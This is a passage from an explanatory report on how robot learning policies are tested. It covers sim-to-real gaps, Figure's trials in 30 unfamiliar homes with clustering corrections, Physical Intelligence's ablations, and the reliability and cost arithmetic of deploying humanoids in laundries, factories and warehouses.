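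The evaluators also answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. A separate group checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them. The published results leave out roughly 900 of the 2,700, and the paper explains that some trials came from earlier versions of the work.

Averaged over all the tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the specialists, both in familiar conditions and when the team changed the conditions. For single tasks, the statistics often couldn't separate them, even with this many trials:

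| Test | Tasks where the fine-tuned model was clearly better |
|---|---|
| Real robot, tasks from the broad training | 2 of 3 |
| Simulation, tasks from the broad training | 3 of 16 |
| The same simulated tasks with new lighting, colours and camera positions | 10 of 16 |
| Real robot, long new tasks, counting full successes | 2 of 5 |
| Real robot, long new tasks, counting steps completed | 4 of 5 |

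The broad training helped most when conditions changed, which is encouraging for using robots in homes. The last two rows show why researchers like partial credit. In one long task, the robot had to core and slice an apple, wipe the knife and put it back in its sheath. The fine-tuned model completed some steps in every trial, while the specialist sometimes completed none.

The Toyota team also found that fine-tuned models needed three to five times less data to match the specialists. When setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a specialist trained on all of them. This agrees with Cowling's results for small amounts of data. Toyota's models kept their average lead when both kinds of model were trained on all the data, but π0.5 didn't. One possible reason is that Toyota's broad training included 545 hours of the team's own data, much of it from the same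 kind of robot.

The fine-tuned models didn't always perform best. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 trials, much worse than the specialist. The robot never moved in 89 of those trials, so freezing isn't limited to cheap arms.

The statistics account for chance variation in testing but not in training, because the team didn't repeat the training. Results can vary a lot between training runs. When Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 50 demonstrations, the four versions scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10. This variation could partly explain differences between single Toyota tasks, though it should mostly even out in the average over many tasks. The team also discovered after the tests that its code had scaled some of the training data wrongly. It repeated only some of the simulated tests with the correction, which made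 little difference in familiar conditions and helped in changed ones.

The absolute success rates are a poor measure of how capable robots are, because the team chose tasks it expected the policies to complete about half the time. If every policy succeeds or every policy fails at a task, the results don't reveal any difference between them. The team found many of its effects only because it ran more trials than usual, and it warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

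### Scores in simulation and on real robots

Running 47,000 trials is much easier in simulation than on real robots, so many papers report only simulated scores. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested how well simulated scores predict real ones. Hickok built a simulated copy of a real SO-101 arm and its surroundings, and trained or fine-tuned policies only on simulated demonstrations. Five systems then attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real table, in a room that was not in the training data.

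| System | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real robot (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that hands grasping to Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 |

The systems ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real robot, although the first system's score also depends heavily on its harness. The match is partly luck, since π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by a single trial on the real robot. The simulated scores were 9 to 31 percentage points too high, and the error varied too much between systems to correct by subtracting a fixed amount. GR00T put a single object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated trials but only 3 of 9 real ones, mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the robot easily knocked it out of place.

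Other simulators underestimate real success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), π0 stacked dishes in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. Both still ranked the policies in roughly the right order, so simulation seems more useful for choosing between policies than for predicting how often one will succeed. However, Hickok cites a test in which an older simulator, SIMPLER, produced a ranking of five policies that agreed only weakly with their ranking on real robots.

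Tasks that need precision are harder to simulate. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general tasks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Adding three precision tasks lowered the correlation to 0.74. One policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones.

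Success rates sometimes differ because the trials follow different rules. Toyota's policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation, where each trial ended at a fixed time even if the robot was about to finish. When the team applied the same time limit to the real trials, the success rate dropped to a level similar to that in simulation.

Simulated safety results deserve the most caution. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in simulation and on a real arm, measuring how often they succeeded and how often they broke safety rules. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success but 0.09 for safety violations. The same kinds of accident happened in both settings, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but the simulation didn't predict how often they would happen on the real arm.

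## Testing whether a skill works in new places

Lei and colleagues' robot folded a towel 250 times in a row, but always at the same table. A household robot would have to fold towels on tables in other people's homes, using the towels it found there. Roboticists call it transfer, or generalization, when a robot succeeds with something that was absent from its training data.

### Six kinds of newness

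A team testing transfer has to choose what will be new. The table lists six possibilities, roughly from easiest to hardest, for a robot that has learned to fold bath towels in one home.

| What is new | Example | What the robot has to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting and background | The same table in the evening, with a newspaper on it | Nothing, if it can ignore the change in its camera images |
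| Object | A much thicker towel | Open the gripper wider and pull harder |
| Room | A lower surface with a wall behind it | Stand and reach differently |
| Home | A stranger's flat | All of the above at once |
| Robot body | Longer arms and other fingers | Make every movement with different joint angles |
| Task | A fitted sheet instead of a towel | Aim for a result that appears in none of its recordings |

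A skill is harder to transfer to a new robot body than to a new home because the policy outputs instructions for one particular machine. For example, bending the elbow to 40° puts the hand in a different place if the forearm is longer.

The order is only a rule of thumb. Just moving a camera and a container made a large difference in Arkhangelskiy's tests, and Lei and colleagues' robots did better with an unfamiliar towel than with an unfamiliar container.

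When a company calls a result "zero-shot", it means that the robot had no training examples of whatever was new, which could be any row of the table. Figure has used the word in at least three ways. *Helix*, a post about an earlier model, applies it to thousands of unfamiliar objects. *Project Go-Big* applies it to robots that learned to get around cluttered places purely from first-person videos filmed by people, so the robot's body was new. In September 2026, the company used it for new homes and objects. It helps to ask "zero examples of what?" and to list what the training did include.

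### Figure's trials in 30 homes

In September, Figure tested Helix 2.5, the successor to the model that unloaded the dishwasher. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put the robot to work in them without any new training.

Figure had first trained the network on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. It then fine-tuned the network separately for making a bed, folding towels and tidying up toys, which produced three policies. The fine-tuning data came from other places, so the robot had been trained on the chores but not in these homes.

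According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure kept each policy fixed across all 30 homes and didn't use results from the homes to choose which version to test. This avoids the problem Cowling ran into, where the version that scored best in one test did worse in the next. The robot used the sofas, beds and tables already in the homes. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the data for the three tasks.

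Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bedding, with nothing in a set position. The evaluation was blind. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. There was no partial credit, so a robot that put 13 of 14 toys in the basket failed.

Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied the counts from Figure's chart:

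| Task | What counted as a success | Total time allowed | Same network without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet spread smoothly | 4 minutes | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 minutes | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy up toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 13 to 15 minutes | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
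| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8.3%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Most news reports repeat the 9% that Figure's text gives for the network without pretraining. Леви's column *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* gives the correct value, 8.3% (35 divided by 420). The error makes Figure's improvement look slightly smaller than it was, so it is no reason to suspect exaggeration.

All-or-nothing scoring lowers success rates on long tasks. If a robot handles each toy correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it handles all 14 correctly with probability p¹⁴, so a 40% success rate means that p is about 94%. The same calculation gives about 89% for each of the four towels. The robot was therefore probably more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, even though toys had the lowest score of the three tasks.

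Sunday Robotics, a rival that is also building a home robot, reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, warns against comparing this with Figure's 62%, because each of Sunday's attempts was one garment and each of Figure's was four towels. A robot that succeeds with 99.1% of single garments would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. Sunday's robot is still well ahead per item, at 99% to Figure's 89%, but this comparison doesn't account for differences in the garments or the test locations.

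### What the comparison proves

The most informative part of Figure's test is the comparison with a network that wasn't pretrained on Index. Figure kept the design, training settings, task data and evaluation the same for both networks, so pretraining is the obvious cause of the rise from 35 successes to 237. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large on all three tasks. Index consists of videos of people, so something in those videos must have carried over to a robot in an unfamiliar home.

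However, a network that starts from random weights is a weak baseline. According to Rivière and Denain, every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model. Figure's own Helix 02 started from a vision-language model. The test shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the pretraining other companies use.

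Figure also says that none of the three tasks makes up more than 1.9% of Index, as evidence that the network wasn't simply trained to do them. But 1.9% of a huge collection can be a lot of training data. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people upload 30 minutes of video every second, so 1.9% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours before filtering, twice the household robot data used to train π0.5.

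### What a company's own test leaves open

Figure chose the homes, the tasks and the date of publication. All the homes were rentals in one part of California, and the 极客公园 reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) similarly says that rented homes vary in layout but may lack everyday mess, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable between the sofa cushions.

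Blind scoring supports the comparison between the two networks better than it supports the 56%. If the judges were lenient about what counts as a smooth duvet, both networks would benefit, and the gap would still be real. Figure fixed its scoring rules in advance, which helps, but outsiders can't recount the successes. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes, which would average 34 seconds per trial if it covered all 420. That is far too short to put 14 toys in a basket, so the video can't show every trial at normal speed.

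Figure also emphasises that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but this adds little to the 56%. If each trial had a 56% chance of success, the chance of failing all 14 trials in a home would be about one in 100,000. The claim does rule out a home in which the robot failed every time, but it would be equally true of a home with one success in 14 trials and a home with no failures.

Two people in the industry criticized the result within days. Tony Zhao, who designed the ACT policy and now runs Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion control company Synapticon, argued that a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place, so a 44% failure rate shows that imitation learning doesn't generalize.

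Zhao is right about usefulness, though he has a competing product. Ensslen conflates poor performance with poor transfer. A robot that succeeds in 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes might also succeed in 56% of trials in the home where it trained, in which case it would transfer perfectly but be bad at the task. The way to measure transfer is to compare success rates in familiar and unfamiliar places.

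Figure made a similar comparison. It found that Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often in the 30 new homes as a Helix 02 policy did on the same task in the place where its training data was collected. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data. This suggests, but doesn't show, that many of the failures had little to do with the homes being new, because the two models differ in other ways, including how Figure pretrained them.

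### Counting homes as well as trials

The 420 trials took place in only 30 homes, and trials in the same home resemble each other. If a bed stands against a wall, the robot may fail to make it every time. We would learn little about beds in general from 14 failures in that home, yet the Wilson interval treats them as 14 independent pieces of evidence.

There is a standard correction. Let p be the overall success rate, so that the variance of a single trial is p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two trials in the same home. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. With m trials in a home, the variance of the number of successes there is the variance of the m trials plus the covariance of every pair:

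> m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For independent trials the last bracket would be 1, so the bracket is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of trials n by it gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

> effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Figure ran an average of 14 trials per home with each network. If ρ, the correlation between trials in the same home, is 0.1, the 420 trials count as 420 / (1 + 13 × 0.1), or about 183, independent trials. The 95% interval for the success rate then widens from 52–61% to 49–63%.

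| ρ | Effective trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52–61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49–63% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46–66% |
| 1 | 30 | 39–72% |

The 0.1 is only an illustration. It would mean that the success rate in a typical home was about 16 percentage points above or below the average, which seems plausible for homes with different beds and floors. If a company publishes the number of successes in each home, anyone can estimate the real value, which makes the company's result much easier to judge.

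The correction hardly affects the comparison between the two networks, because 56% against 8% would be very unlikely to be luck even if each home counted as a single trial. It matters more for planning a test, because adding homes gives more information than adding trials in the same homes. With the same ρ of 0.1, four trials in each of 105 homes would also make 420 trials but would count as 323 independent trials instead of 183.

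It also makes the sample question from the second section less predictable. That test has ten trials in each of 20 homes, so with a ρ of 0.1 its 200 trials are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. A robot with a true success rate of 93% would then pass about 90% of the time, down from 96% if all the trials were independent. A robot with a true rate of 85% would pass about 8% of the time, up from 3%, because the company might happen to test in easy homes.

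No formula corrects for the choice of homes. If all 30 were tidier than average, the interval would be centred on the wrong number, and testing in more homes of the same sort would narrow the interval without correcting it.

### Training in many homes

Physical Intelligence had already studied what makes a policy work in new homes. Black and colleagues trained several versions of π0.5, each without one source of training data. They tested the versions on ordinary cleaning, such as putting dishes in the sink, and on moving objects named in the instruction into a drawer. Some of these objects were of kinds absent from the robot data.

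| Training data | Cleaning: success | Drawer: followed the instruction | Drawer: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without data from the older π0 collection, made with other types of robot | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 33% | 31% |

These success rates are the share of objects that ended up in the right place. They therefore include partial credit, so the 83% isn't comparable with Figure's 56%.

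The most striking result is in the last row. Without the recordings from stationary arms in many other homes, instruction following in the drawer test fell from 94% to 33%, even though those arms couldn't drive around a kitchen and the mobile robot still had its own 400 hours of household data. Success fell to 31%, which suggests that the robot nearly always managed to move the object when it went for the right one. It had mostly lost the ability to connect the words with the object in front of it. Leaving out the older collection did more damage to the robot's handling of objects. In that case it followed the instruction 67% of the time but succeeded only 49% of the time.

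Web data made no real difference to ordinary cleaning but improved results by 20 points in the drawer test, where the robot had to recognise unfamiliar kinds of object.

Black and colleagues also varied the number of homes in the mobile robot's training data. Performance in new homes rose steadily, and with about 100 homes it came close to that of a model also trained in the test homes. Ensslen's argument requires this comparison of familiar and unfamiliar places. For simple tidying, training in about 100 varied homes may be enough for the policy to work about as well in a new home as in a familiar one. Reducing the remaining failures would then require better skills, for example through the reinforcement learning that took Lei and colleagues' robot to 100% success.

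The result may not extend to harder chores. Putting a plate in a sink takes much the same movement in any kitchen, but how to work a tap or a dishwasher rack depends on its design, and 100 homes may not include every design.

### New bodies and new tasks

π0.7 folded laundry on a robot for which it had no laundry data, which tested a new combination of robot and task. Physical Intelligence reports that the model folded a T-shirt as well as expert operators did on their first attempts when controlling the same robot remotely. This baseline is sensible because it allows for the limits of the hardware, but it is also low, since even an expert is clumsy at first with an unfamiliar machine.

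Part of the company's method should help with such pairings. Along with the instruction, the model can receive a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, such as the same kitchen with the fridge door open. The policy then acts to make the scene match the picture. A separate network generates these pictures. Because it was trained on web images and videos of people, it can depict appliances that no robot in the training data had used.

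Physical Intelligence also analyzed how an earlier model learned from recordings of people. In a network with no robot pretraining, recordings of humans and of robots produced quite separate patterns of activity. As the company pretrained on more varied robot data, the patterns overlapped more, and the robot got better at tasks for which it had only human recordings. Varied training data seems to help with new bodies as well as new homes.

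The hardest case in the table is a new task. Physical Intelligence had a robot load a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person told it each step. The company can then use the recorded coaching to train the part of the model that chooses the steps, so that the robot does the whole task by itself. It helps to check which version a video shows, because in the coached version a person chose every step and the robot needed only skills it already had, such as opening, picking up and putting down. The coached version is still real progress, since Physical Intelligence says that earlier models often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless someone fine-tuned them for the task.

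A claim that a robot learned a task from one demonstration needs the same care. Suppose a robot folds a napkin after watching somebody do it once. If it had already trained on thousands of towels, the demonstration may only have helped it choose among skills it already had. Running the same model without the demonstration is a useful check. If it folds 60% of napkins without the demonstration and 65% with it, the demonstration taught it very little. If it goes from 0% to 65%, it has learned something, and the next question is how different the task was from those in its training. The new recipe in Rivière and Denain's cooking task would be a test of this kind.

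### How rarely anyone tests it

Rivière and Denain concluded from their review of 14 tasks that teams rarely demonstrate transfer, and that readers shouldn't assume a skill transfers unless a team has explicitly tested it. They consider the lack of transfer the main bottleneck for most uses. A warehouse can do without transfer, but a home robot needs to handle new items, such as a new duvet, without retraining.

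Their finding predates both π0.7 and Helix 2.5, but the new results change it less than they might seem to. Rivière and Denain had already made an exception for laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's robots had managed in homes they hadn't seen before. Figure's trials cover the same two areas, adding counts, strict scoring and a controlled comparison. They show that a humanoid can do this work in unfamiliar homes more often than not. They don't cover chores such as cleaning a kitchen, watering plants or taking out the rubbish, for which Rivière and Denain found that transfer was essentially untested.

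The sweet potato does bear on one of the problems they listed as open, using appliances with unfamiliar controls. Another was handling objects in unexpected states, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty, or a pan with dried food instead of fresh. A test in 30 homes with clean toys and towels wouldn't reveal much about the second problem, however different the homes were.

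Of the ten tasks in the sample question, Figure's trials cover making a bed, putting away loose items and part of folding laundry. The robot would need to raise its success rate from 56% to 90% on whole tasks of similar length. It would also need to put toys away faster. Figure allowed it a minute per toy, but a person can clear 14 toys in a minute or two, so the question's rules would give the robot at most eight minutes for all 14.

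## From a demonstration to paid work

A robot could pass the sample question's test in 20 homes and still not be worth hiring. A paying customer also needs to know how many hours the robot runs before something breaks, how often a person has to step in, how much work it does in a day, how long it takes to set up, whether people can safely stand next to it, and what it costs, including repairs. Even an accurate four-minute video can't show most of this.

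Few humanoids do regular work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. He puts the number working in the low thousands and says buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment.

### Sixty-one actions in a row

Figure's Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a sequence of 61 actions. Suppose that the robot gets each action right with probability p, that its mistakes are independent, and that any mistake ends the task. It then finishes with probability p⁶¹, so for a 90% chance of finishing it needs:

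> p = 0.9^(1/61) = 0.9983

To finish loading a dishwasher 90% of the time, a robot must get 99.83% of its actions right, or make about one mistake in 580 actions. A robot that gets 99% of its actions right would finish only 54% of the time, and one that gets 95% right would finish 4% of the time. Even at 90%, a robot used once a day would leave its owner with a half-loaded dishwasher about three times a month.

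Robots can often try again, so each attempt can be much less reliable. Figure credits its robot with "implicit error recovery" in the dishwasher task. If a robot notices a failed action and gets a second attempt, the task ends only if both attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)². Keeping that probability at 0.17% requires a p of only 95.8%, or 88% with three attempts. At 88%, the robot would need about eight extra attempts during the task, adding roughly half a minute to the four minutes.

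This calculation is somewhat optimistic because the attempts aren't independent. A robot that misses a glass because of glare will probably miss it again for the same reason. Retrying also can't mend a dropped glass, so mistakes that the robot can't undo still have to stay below about one in 580 actions.

Errors are much easier to recover from in some jobs than in others. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes a robot from the French start-up Gobano that puts a difficult towel back on the pile and tries it again later. This is acceptable in a laundry because the order of the towels doesn't matter. Rivière and Denain point out that timing makes errors unrecoverable in cooking, since the onions keep burning while the robot looks for the spoon.

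Taku, a wheeled robot that Dyna Robotics introduced in September 2026, does a longer task than the dishwasher robot. World Journal's *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人 會洗衣、烘乾、折毛巾* reports that one laundry cycle takes about 79 steps and 13 decisions, such as whether to stop folding when the dryer finishes. If Taku couldn't recover from errors, it would need a 99.87% success rate on each step to complete 90% of cycles. Taku picks up towels it has dropped and presses a button again if the first press failed. The company says Taku can work alone for up to an hour.

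### Twenty hours at a quarter of human speed

Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but argued that a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for this. To match a person's eight-hour shift in 20 hours, a robot must work at 8/20, or 40%, of human speed.

| Robot's speed | Human hours of work done in 20 hours |
|---|---|
| 60% of a person's | 12 |
| 40% | 8 |
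| 33% (three times slower) | 6.7 |
| 25% (four times slower) | 5 |
| 10% (ten times slower) | 2 |

A robot can therefore be at most two and a half times slower, so the claim fails across the whole range they give, though only narrowly at the fast end. If someone on an eight-hour shift works for seven hours because of breaks, the robot needs only 35% of their speed. A slower robot may also be worth buying if two of them cost less than one worker.

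Human help reduces the time a robot saves. If an attendant spends six minutes of every hour putting towels back within reach or restarting the robot, that adds up to two hours of work over 20 hours. A robot that does five human hours of work in that time therefore saves only three, and one that works at 10% of a person's speed saves nothing. Dyna's team makes the same point in a company video, saying that a robot that needs someone to feed it, reset it and rescue it has created a new job, robot babysitter.

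There also has to be enough work to fill 20 hours a day. Chef Robotics' *100 million servings and counting* explains that the company, whose robots portion out food, avoided fast-casual restaurants because they assemble meals for only about four hours a day. Food factories run their lines for 16. At a quarter of human speed, a robot would do one human hour of work a day in the restaurant and four in the factory. Longer hours make up for low speed only when the work can wait. On a production line, the next station needs the part right away, so a robot that is four times too slow holds up everybody after it, and the owner would need four robots side by side.

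Some humanoids can't work long hours because they overheat. Unitree's G1 needs ten-minute cooling breaks, so it works between a third and 60% of the time, or 6.7 to 12 hours out of 20. If it also takes four times as long as a person to do a task, it does at most the work a person does in three hours. This is a big improvement, since a year or two earlier a G1 could carry a light box for about five minutes and then needed half an hour or more to cool, according to Understanding AI. It is unclear whether other makers' robots have the same problem, according to the same source, because Unitree saves money on components.

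For housework, Rivière and Denain's argument is better. If a robot folds the laundry while its owner is at work, the owner doesn't care much whether it takes 20 minutes or two hours.

### Dyna's towels and napkins

Dyna has the strongest published evidence that a learned policy can run for a long time. According to the company, many AI models hit errors a few hours into a shift, and SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the resulting troubleshooting raises costs and cuts output. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that Dyna's first model, DYNA-1, overcame this problem in stages, going from needing frequent help to running alone for eight hours, then for 24 hours at low output, and finally for 24 hours at high output. A second model, which scores the robot's performance, helped it detect its own errors and recover.

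Rivière and Denain report that in the 24-hour test, two arms folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. SiliconANGLE reports more than 700 napkins. At that speed, 24 hours of folding equals about 14.4 hours of human work, so in this test the long hours made up for the slowness.

The 60% figure is for a robot that folded about 35 napkins an hour, which implies that the person it was compared with folded only about one a minute. Spindle (2025), a company that sells to laundries, cites a trade magazine's figure of about 120 towels an hour by hand, and 35 an hour is about 30% of that. The comparison is rough, because restaurant napkins may need a more careful fold than towels. But companies choose whom to time, and that choice can move the result from one side of the 40% line to the other.

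Zero interventions in 24 hours is also consistent with a true rate of up to one every eight hours. This follows from the rule of three, by which a run of T hours without an intervention is consistent with a rate of up to 3/T an hour. A company would have to run its robot for 420 hours without an intervention to show that it needs help less than once a week when working 20 hours a day.

Dyna's paid work is on a larger scale. Over three months, its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients of a laundry business, which accepted 99% of them. Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in regular use, according to heise online. If they ran that long every day, they folded about 140 towels an hour. That is more than a person folds by hand, so several robots probably shared the work. The 99% acceptance rate doesn't show how often staff had to help.

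Gobano had a similar result in late 2026. Its robot worked an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a worker's hourly output, which equals about 12 hours of human work. Two companies have now reported that a robot can do more than one person's daily work on uniform towels or napkins by working long hours at well over 40% of human speed.

### Figure's robots at BMW and on a conveyor

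Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two of Figure's humanoids worked at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. They took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 90,000 parts loaded, 1,250 hours worked and 30,000 cars to which the robots contributed.

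Each cycle loads three parts, so the 90,000 parts correspond to 30,000 cars, and the robots did only one step on each car. Over the whole pilot they averaged 72 parts an hour, or one set of three every 150 seconds. That is 56% of the required pace, since the line needed a set every 84 seconds. Figure doesn't explain the difference. The hours may include early testing or time when the line had stopped, so the average doesn't prove that the robots were too slow.

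Figure aimed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no interventions (a person pausing or resetting the robot) during a shift. It published these targets but not the rates it achieved. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles of 84 seconds. The two targets are somewhat at odds because a robot that just met the 99% target would misplace parts about four times a shift, and either the robot or a person would have to correct each error.

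The factory also had to change. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Physical AI Arrives* lists extra barriers and partitions, and better 5G coverage in the hall so that the robot could work without interruption. BMW Group says it had to involve its IT, occupational safety, process and logistics staff early. A customer pays for all of this, though a video of the robot loading parts would not show it.

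The most common hardware failure was in the forearm, where a lot of moving cable and electronics had to fit into a small, hot space. Figure redesigned the forearm for the next model, Figure 03, and retired all its Figure 02 robots. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka announces that Figure 03 will sort parts into trolleys at the same factory. A second project with the same customer is better evidence than most of the numbers, though BMW still calls humanoids a complement to its existing automation.

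Figure has also filmed a humanoid turning packages on a conveyor so that a scanner can read their barcodes. It worked for an hour in an uncut video, succeeded with over 95% of packages and took about four times as long as an average worker. This robot, in the table's fourth row, does five human hours of work in 20 hours. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no customer using it for this job.

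### Robots behind barriers

Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and picks warehouse items, is close to human speed on each operation, so over a long day it does more than a person. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. For an arm that handles 300 items an hour, 99% means three problems an hour and 99.9% means about one every three hours. At the higher rate, one attendant could look after many more arms. Vulcan works in a zone that people don't enter, so Amazon doesn't have to prove that the arm is safe to stand beside.

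Galbot's robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse has an easier job, taking boxes off a shelf one at a time and dropping them into a chute for delivery workers. Understanding AI's reporter timed it in May 2026 at about 40 seconds a box. If a person takes ten seconds, the robot takes four times as long and can't make up the difference by working 20 hours. Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast, which would put them at 50% of human speed, enough to make up the difference. Every new product also needs about five minutes of training. A warehouse that added 20 products a week would spend less than two hours a week on this, which is tolerable, but a robot in a home meets new objects all the time and has no technician.

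Agility's humanoid, Digit, mostly moves totes, the plastic crates that warehouses use. The company keeps it in an enclosure away from workers because a legged robot has to balance actively, and if its motors stop, it may fall on someone. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI about a few robots that had worked for a while and then began to collapse when they crouched, though they worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps it pulled a cable loose whenever the leg bent. No demonstration lasts long enough to reveal a fault like that. Finding it took many hours of operation across a fleet, and Agility now reports more than 65,000 hours across nine facilities.

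Agility plans to let Digit work near people by making it slow down or stop when someone comes close. The Robot Report writes that the next version, due in 2027, is meant for shared spaces and will lift up to 22.7 kg. Slowing down for people will reduce its output, so a robot that reaches 40% of human speed in a cage may not reach it in a busy aisle.

Other makers use wheels, which keep a robot standing when the power fails but can't climb stairs. The Swiss start-up Embodied AI (2026) put its factory robot on wheels and moved the heavy motors out of the arms and into the torso, so that the arms give way when they hit someone.

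Agility became a listed company in November 2026, so its accounts are public, which is rare in this field. It took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, and sold no robots. In 2025 it lost $138.1 million on revenue of $1.78 million. Da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that about 64% of that revenue came from related parties, and that more than half of the year's revenue came from five robots bought by one of Agility's investors.

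Agility also has more than $300 million in orders for the next Digit, but customers can hold back if the robot misses agreed milestones or specifications. Nexithon Technologies describes an order of that size as 1,000 robots for a single related party. *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. That is real work, but a person moving one tote every 20 seconds would move 100,000 in about 14 working weeks.

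### What conventional automation could do instead

Most of these jobs have a conventional solution. Understanding AI attributes this to companies looking for tasks that vary too much for ordinary automation but not too much for current AI, which is a narrow range. The verdicts in the table are about the task, not any particular site.

| Robot and task | Could conventional automation do it? | Why a customer might still want the robot |
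|---|---|---|
| Dyna and Gobano: folding towels | Yes, in a large laundry | A small laundry can't keep a folding machine busy |
| Figure at BMW: loading sheet metal | Yes, with a robot arm and suitable racks | It can use racks and bins meant for people |
| Figure: turning packages on a conveyor | Largely, with scanners that read several sides | It can handle soft and rigid packages together |
| Vulcan: stowing and picking varied goods | No, not across such a range of items | People are the main alternative |
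| Galbot: picking boxes of medicine | Yes, with a dispensing machine | It can use existing shelves |
| Digit: moving totes | Yes, with conveyors or wheeled robots | The owner doesn't have to rebuild the warehouse |

In a large laundry, a pair of robot arms that folds towels one by one competes with a machine that is many times faster. According to Spindle, a folding machine folds 800 to 1,000 towels an hour, while a person folds about 120. Feeding towels into the machine used to be manual work, but the International Federation of Robotics' *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) describes a robot system that does this too.

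The learned robot's advantage is that it requires less rebuilding of the workplace, and some businesses value that. Staples Canada, for example, replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots. But BMW's barriers and partitions show that a humanoid doesn't always fit into a human workplace without changes to the workplace.

### The price of the job

A robot's price has historically been well under half the total cost of deployment, according to Understanding AI, because customers also pay for installation, programming, safety equipment and support.

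Rivière and Denain list Figure 03 at $130,000. If the total cost is twice that, and the robot works 20 hours a day for 300 days a year at a quarter of human speed, it does 1,500 human hours of work a year. Over three years, each human hour of work costs about $58. At 40% of human speed the cost drops to $36, and at 60% to $24. These estimates are illustrative, and a three-year life is a generous assumption, since Figure retired the Figure 02 within a few weeks or months of its 11-month pilot. A one-year life would triple each hourly cost.

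Better software lowers costs by making the robot faster and reducing the programming it needs. It does much less to reduce the cost of forearms, batteries and circuit boards. Learned policies are also harder to debug than scripts, because nobody can open a neural network and find the line of code that made the robot drop a part.

### NEO and the remote expert

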